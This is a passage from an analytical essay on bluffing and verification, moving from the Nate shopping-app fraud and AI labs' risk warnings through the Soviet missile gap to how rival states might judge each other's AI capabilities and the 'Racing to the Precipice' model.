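Nate was a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that its AI could complete purchases on online stores without human help. Saniger raised more than $40 million. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. They alleged that the app automated effectively none of its purchases and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center were completing the orders by hand.

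Using the app was a poor test, because the customer received the same shoes whether software or a person had filled in the order form. The company's internal automation figures were a better test, but prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to them.

Nate's display cost money, since somebody had to pay the contractors. But only a false claim risks the legal penalty, and in practice only if someone exposes it. This is close to the 1995 mantis shrimp model, in which a threat adds to the signaler's losses only if it fails.

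The penalty also came late. Nate had run out of money and sold its assets in January 2023, more than two years before the charges, and its investors lost nearly everything. A soft mantis shrimp only has to keep up its bluff for a few days before its shell hardens, whereas a startup that fakes its product while trying to build the real one may never finish it.

### When true warnings sound like boasts

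Exaggeration by some companies also makes honest ones harder to believe. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines this problem for warnings about risk, using two competing AI labs that each have private evidence of how dangerous the technology is becoming. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that acts on an inflated warning may lose ground in the race, so each has reason to doubt the other's warnings.

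In one result, the labs fear losing their position so much that they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. In another, a lab that picks evidence to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in the evidence it shares. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

Mythos fits this fairly well. The announcement was both a warning and an advertisement, and Schneier and Lie objected that it led with its most spectacular successes. OpenAI could probably judge it well because it was finishing a similar model. Most people who maintain software had no such way to check it, but ignoring a true warning could harm them far more than some unnecessary patching, so it made sense to prepare even if they suspected hype.

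Independent evaluators can verify some claims for everyone else, but their tests are becoming too easy. AISI's set of short cyber tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. Such a test can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has had the same problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less.

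In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models could complete work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the length of task that models could handle was doubling about every 3.6 months. AISI had earlier used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months at a stricter 80% success rate.

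Longer tests are expensive because people must also attempt them to show how hard they are. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the work of designing the tasks. At either rate of doubling, models would go from 27-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks in about a month.

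## States: false strength, hidden strength and arms races

A government can't find out how strong a rival state's AI is by subpoenaing records or hiring the engineers' former auditors. States have long had the same problem judging each other's weapons, and a few writers have used animal signals to understand it.

### Animal signals in diplomacy

*The Peacock's Tale* (Blumstein, Atran and colleagues, 2012) draws eight lessons for foreign policy from animal behavior. One is that threats should be costly and should escalate in steps. Rival red deer strut side by side, then bellow, and lock antlers only if neither backs away, so badly matched animals find out before they fight. Another is that a display becomes less effective when it is repeated. Egypt ran 40 military exercises on Israel's borders before it attacked in 1973, and by then Israel had learned to discount a troop buildup.

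The evidence for these lessons consists of examples picked to illustrate them. In a published reply, the political scientist James Fearon objected that none of the eight lessons was new. Economists had worked out by the early 1970s that a signal is reliable when it would cost a bluffer more than an honest sender. He added that free signals can also inform, for instance when two governments' interests overlap enough that neither gains by lying.

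Another reply, by Olivier Morin, separates signals that are expensive to produce, such as a nuclear test, from threats that are easy to make but risky afterwards. Morin counts only the first kind as costly signals in the biological sense. That seems too narrow, since intruders in Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons's model have reason to heed a meral spread that is risky only if it fails. A government's threat could work the same way if exposure would harm the government enough.

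In the Nautilus essay *The Wild World of Threats*, the psychologist David Barash retells Caldwell's mantis shrimp experiments and argues that nuclear deterrence has a similar credibility problem. Barash also writes that in the wild, about 85% of residents that perform the meral spread have hard shells, which would make roughly 15% of the threats bluffs.

Barash's book *Threats* (2020) goes further and rejects nuclear deterrence altogether. *When deterrence doesn't work*, published by Oxford University Press, lists ten of Barash's objections, including past near misses and the assumption that leaders stay rational in a crisis. These objections rest on human history and psychology, and the animals only illustrate them. Nuclear deterrence also differs from the bluff of a soft mantis shrimp, which can't carry out its threat. A nuclear power can, and its enemies doubt only that it would. A state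 that claims weapons it doesn't have is a closer parallel to the shrimp.

### The Soviet missile bluff

On August 26, 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then claimed much more. In February 1959, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA histories and documents, he announced that the country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles." CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June.

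Many Americans already expected the United States to fall behind the Soviet Union in missiles, and they called this expected shortfall the missile gap. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, warned that the Soviets would have "several times as many" missiles as the United States.

The table compares the forecast US intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers later analysis found. The last column comes from *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written in September 1961, so its figures for 1962 and 1963 are plans.

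| Middle of | Forecast Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual Soviet launchers | US ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 140–200 | 4 | 42 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 38 | 126 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 91 | 363 |

In 1961 the United States also had 80 submarine-launched Polaris missiles and more than 1,700 bombers, so the gap was in its favor.

Khrushchev's boasts explain only part of the error. The agencies had little direct evidence, so they reasoned from what Soviet industry could produce. The low end of their February 1960 forecast was based on the output of one missile plant and the high end on the output of two. But the first Soviet ICBM needed a huge launch complex, and crews couldn't leave it fueled for long. Soviet leaders had apparently decided around 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. The American analysts were roughly right about Soviet capacity but overestimated how much of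 it the Soviets had chosen to use.

Institutional interests also raised the estimates. In August 1960 the agencies made new forecasts for mid-1963, described in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. These ranged from 200 launchers (the Army and Navy) to 700 (the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large missile threat). The agencies had not positively identified any operational launch site outside the test range. The Army's intelligence chief argued that this absence was important evidence and that ignoring it led to overestimates. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, had calculated that a large program would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide, but nobody had found them.

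### How satellites made probing cheap

Until 1960, the best way for the United States to observe Soviet forces was to fly U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory. Each flight endangered the pilot and risked a diplomatic crisis, and President Eisenhower suspended the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. On May 1, 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, which ended the flights over the Soviet Union.

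That August, the first successful camera mission of the Corona satellite program returned more usable photography of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. The resolution was worse, but no pilot was at risk and the satellites could cover far more ground. Coverage mattered because the analysts needed photographs of nearly everywhere to show that there were no missile sites beyond those they had already found.

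Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, also reported in spring 1961 that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent, but he warned that the country would eventually have many missiles.

In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 long-range missile launchers. According to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, they also credited the Soviet Union with 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The Soviet threat was therefore partly real, although Khrushchev had exaggerated the long-range part of a large arsenal.

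The United States then exposed the bluff in public. In October 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could by striking first. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed excerpts in which he contrasted Soviet "bluster" with "the hard facts of United States nuclear superiority."

### A bluff that arms the rival

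When a mantis shrimp's bluff works, the intruder leaves and the contest is over. The intruder can't respond by growing bigger clubs, but a state can respond to a rival's apparent strength by building more weapons. The United States did this after the 1957 launches, when it began or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. By September 1961, McNamara was planning for 1,887 ICBMs and Polaris missiles by mid-1967.

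It is less clear how much of this the bluff caused. The first surge followed the test and Sputnik, which weren't bluffs. Later decisions came when senior officials had begun to doubt the gap. Gilpatric recalled in a WGBH interview that by February or March 1961 he and McNamara had concluded that the gap favored America. On March 28, in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961), Kennedy nevertheless asked for 29 Polaris submarines instead of 19 and for double the production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. He justified the extra capacity as insurance against uncertainty about what other countries might build.

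The CIA's draft *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) maintains that the forecasts contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it. It seems safe to conclude only that Soviet exaggeration and secrecy made a large buildup easier to justify, and that the buildup continued after the justification had gone.

The Soviet Union gained little from its bluff. Khrushchev set the Western powers a six-month deadline over Berlin in late 1958, but it lapsed when NATO held together. The bluff also had to last much longer than a mantis shrimp's, because the Soviet Union had to wait years for its second generation of missiles. That delay gave the United States time to build a much larger force.

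Exposing the bluff was also dangerous for both sides. Haydn Belfield suggests in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that Gilpatric's speech humiliated Khrushchev, who had withdrawn the latest Berlin ultimatum four days earlier, and may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. Belfield also treats the largest nuclear test in history, on October 30, as a response to the speech, but this is doubtful because Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke.

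### What a rival can see of a state's AI

Large data centers are visible from space, and the chips and electricity they need leave traces in trade and power records. Belfield suggests watching for these signs, and for leading researchers who stop publishing. Released models are even easier to assess, because a rival can use them. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can run and study it.

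Unreleased models and research methods are much harder to observe. Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview shows that a developer's best public model may not be its best model. Analysts can learn a good deal about a weapon from a photograph of its missile site, but a photograph of a data center doesn't show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, or how efficiently they do either.

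Estimating a country's AI capabilities from its chips is like estimating Soviet missiles from the capacity of one or two plants. It gives a rough upper limit, which better methods can raise without any new construction. Released models give a lower limit. A government can exaggerate or understate its capabilities within that range.

Some Western observers have overestimated China's position in AI. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and relied heavily on research from abroad. Belfield credits the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, with easing similar fears. Its researchers found that the United States and its allies dominated the supply chain for advanced chips, and that over 85% of Chinese PhD students in the United States intended to stay.

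This is evidence about the early 2020s, and observers have also made the opposite mistake. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many of them with a reasoning model close to OpenAI's best public one. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that on general tests China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Neither figure covers what companies or governments in either country have not made public.

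An overestimate also doesn't prove that anyone bluffed. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, believed they were racing Germany. But German leaders had decided in 1942 against a large bomb program and hadn't boasted of one. The Americans feared what German physicists might plausibly do. In the mid-1950s, US agencies similarly expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers, when it had about 30 of the main new type.

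Belfield presents these cases as a warning to AI researchers who may one day feel they have to join a sprint against China. Commenters on the essay pointed out that it gives much less attention to mistakes in the other direction, such as the American belief that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, when they needed four years after the war. Belfield agreed that the essay doesn't establish which error is more common. Overreacting can also be reasonable, since a German bomb would have been far worse than a wasted American program.

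### Reasons to hide strength

A state that fears sabotage or attack has an incentive to hide its strength, the opposite of Khrushchev's. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage a state's attempt to dominate through AI, with cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centers. If they are right, a government with an unusually strong system should keep quiet about it, at least until the system can be protected. Announcing a breakthrough might also show rivals which line of research is worth copying or stealing.

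States have concealed real strength before. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret. In the 1970s the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons program in history after signing a treaty that banned it. That program began partly because Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat too, although President Nixon had truthfully announced the end of the American program in 1969. A state that expects its rivals to hide their strength may not be reassured even when one of them truthfully admits weakness.

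A state can also bluff about its strength while hiding the weapons it has. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at a single unprotected site. Secrecy protected the bluff by keeping the Americans from counting the missiles, and it also made the missiles harder to target.

It makes sense for a state to exaggerate its strength when the danger is immediate and its rival can't easily check, and to hide its strength when the rival could destroy or copy what it discovered. Mantis shrimps have no similar reason to hide their strength, because a hard-shelled resident has little to lose by revealing it. An AI company that needs customers and investors will often advertise abilities that its government might prefer to hide.

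### Whether verification calms a race

If fear of an imaginary lead drives an arms race, better information should slow it. Belfield takes this view and wants more research on ways to detect a rival's sprint. The view assumes that states arm in response to what they believe about each other, that they tend to overestimate their rivals, and that they will stop when they learn they were wrong.

The missile gap gives this view mixed support. American officials learned in 1961 that the Soviets were not ahead in missiles, yet they kept building. But the Air Force and Navy had asked for a total of 3,569 ICBMs and Polaris missiles by 1967, almost twice what McNamara recommended. His main objection was that the extra missiles would destroy few additional targets. He also wrote that if the Soviets built more than expected, the United States would find out in time to respond. Without that confidence,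 the larger request would have been harder to refuse.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a less comforting result in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

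The figures below are the average chances of disaster in the model when two teams both play their best strategies. Each team regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

| What each team knows | Capability from 0 to 1 | Capability from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% |
| Both | 67% | 42% |

When teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, cutting safety a little improves their odds of winning only a little. If all capabilities are known, the leader can be as safe as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, for example, it can set its safety level s at 0.3 and still match a rival that takes no precautions. A team that discovers it is nearly tied has to give up almost all its safety.

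This is weaker evidence against verification than it first appears. A government presumably knows roughly how strong its own AI is, so inspecting a rival's AI moves it from the second row to the third. That step makes no difference in the first column. In the second, it raises the danger by nine percentage points, but most of the danger comes from teams learning their own strength. The result also depends on what the inspection finds. A government that learned it had a commanding lead, as the United States did in 1961, could be more careful, while one that learned its rival was three months behind might not feel able to.

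The model also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything and that the teams can't make a deal. Inspectors in the model could reveal only how capable each side is. If they could also check whether a rival was taking agreed precautions, each government could slow down without trusting the other, a benefit the model can't represent.
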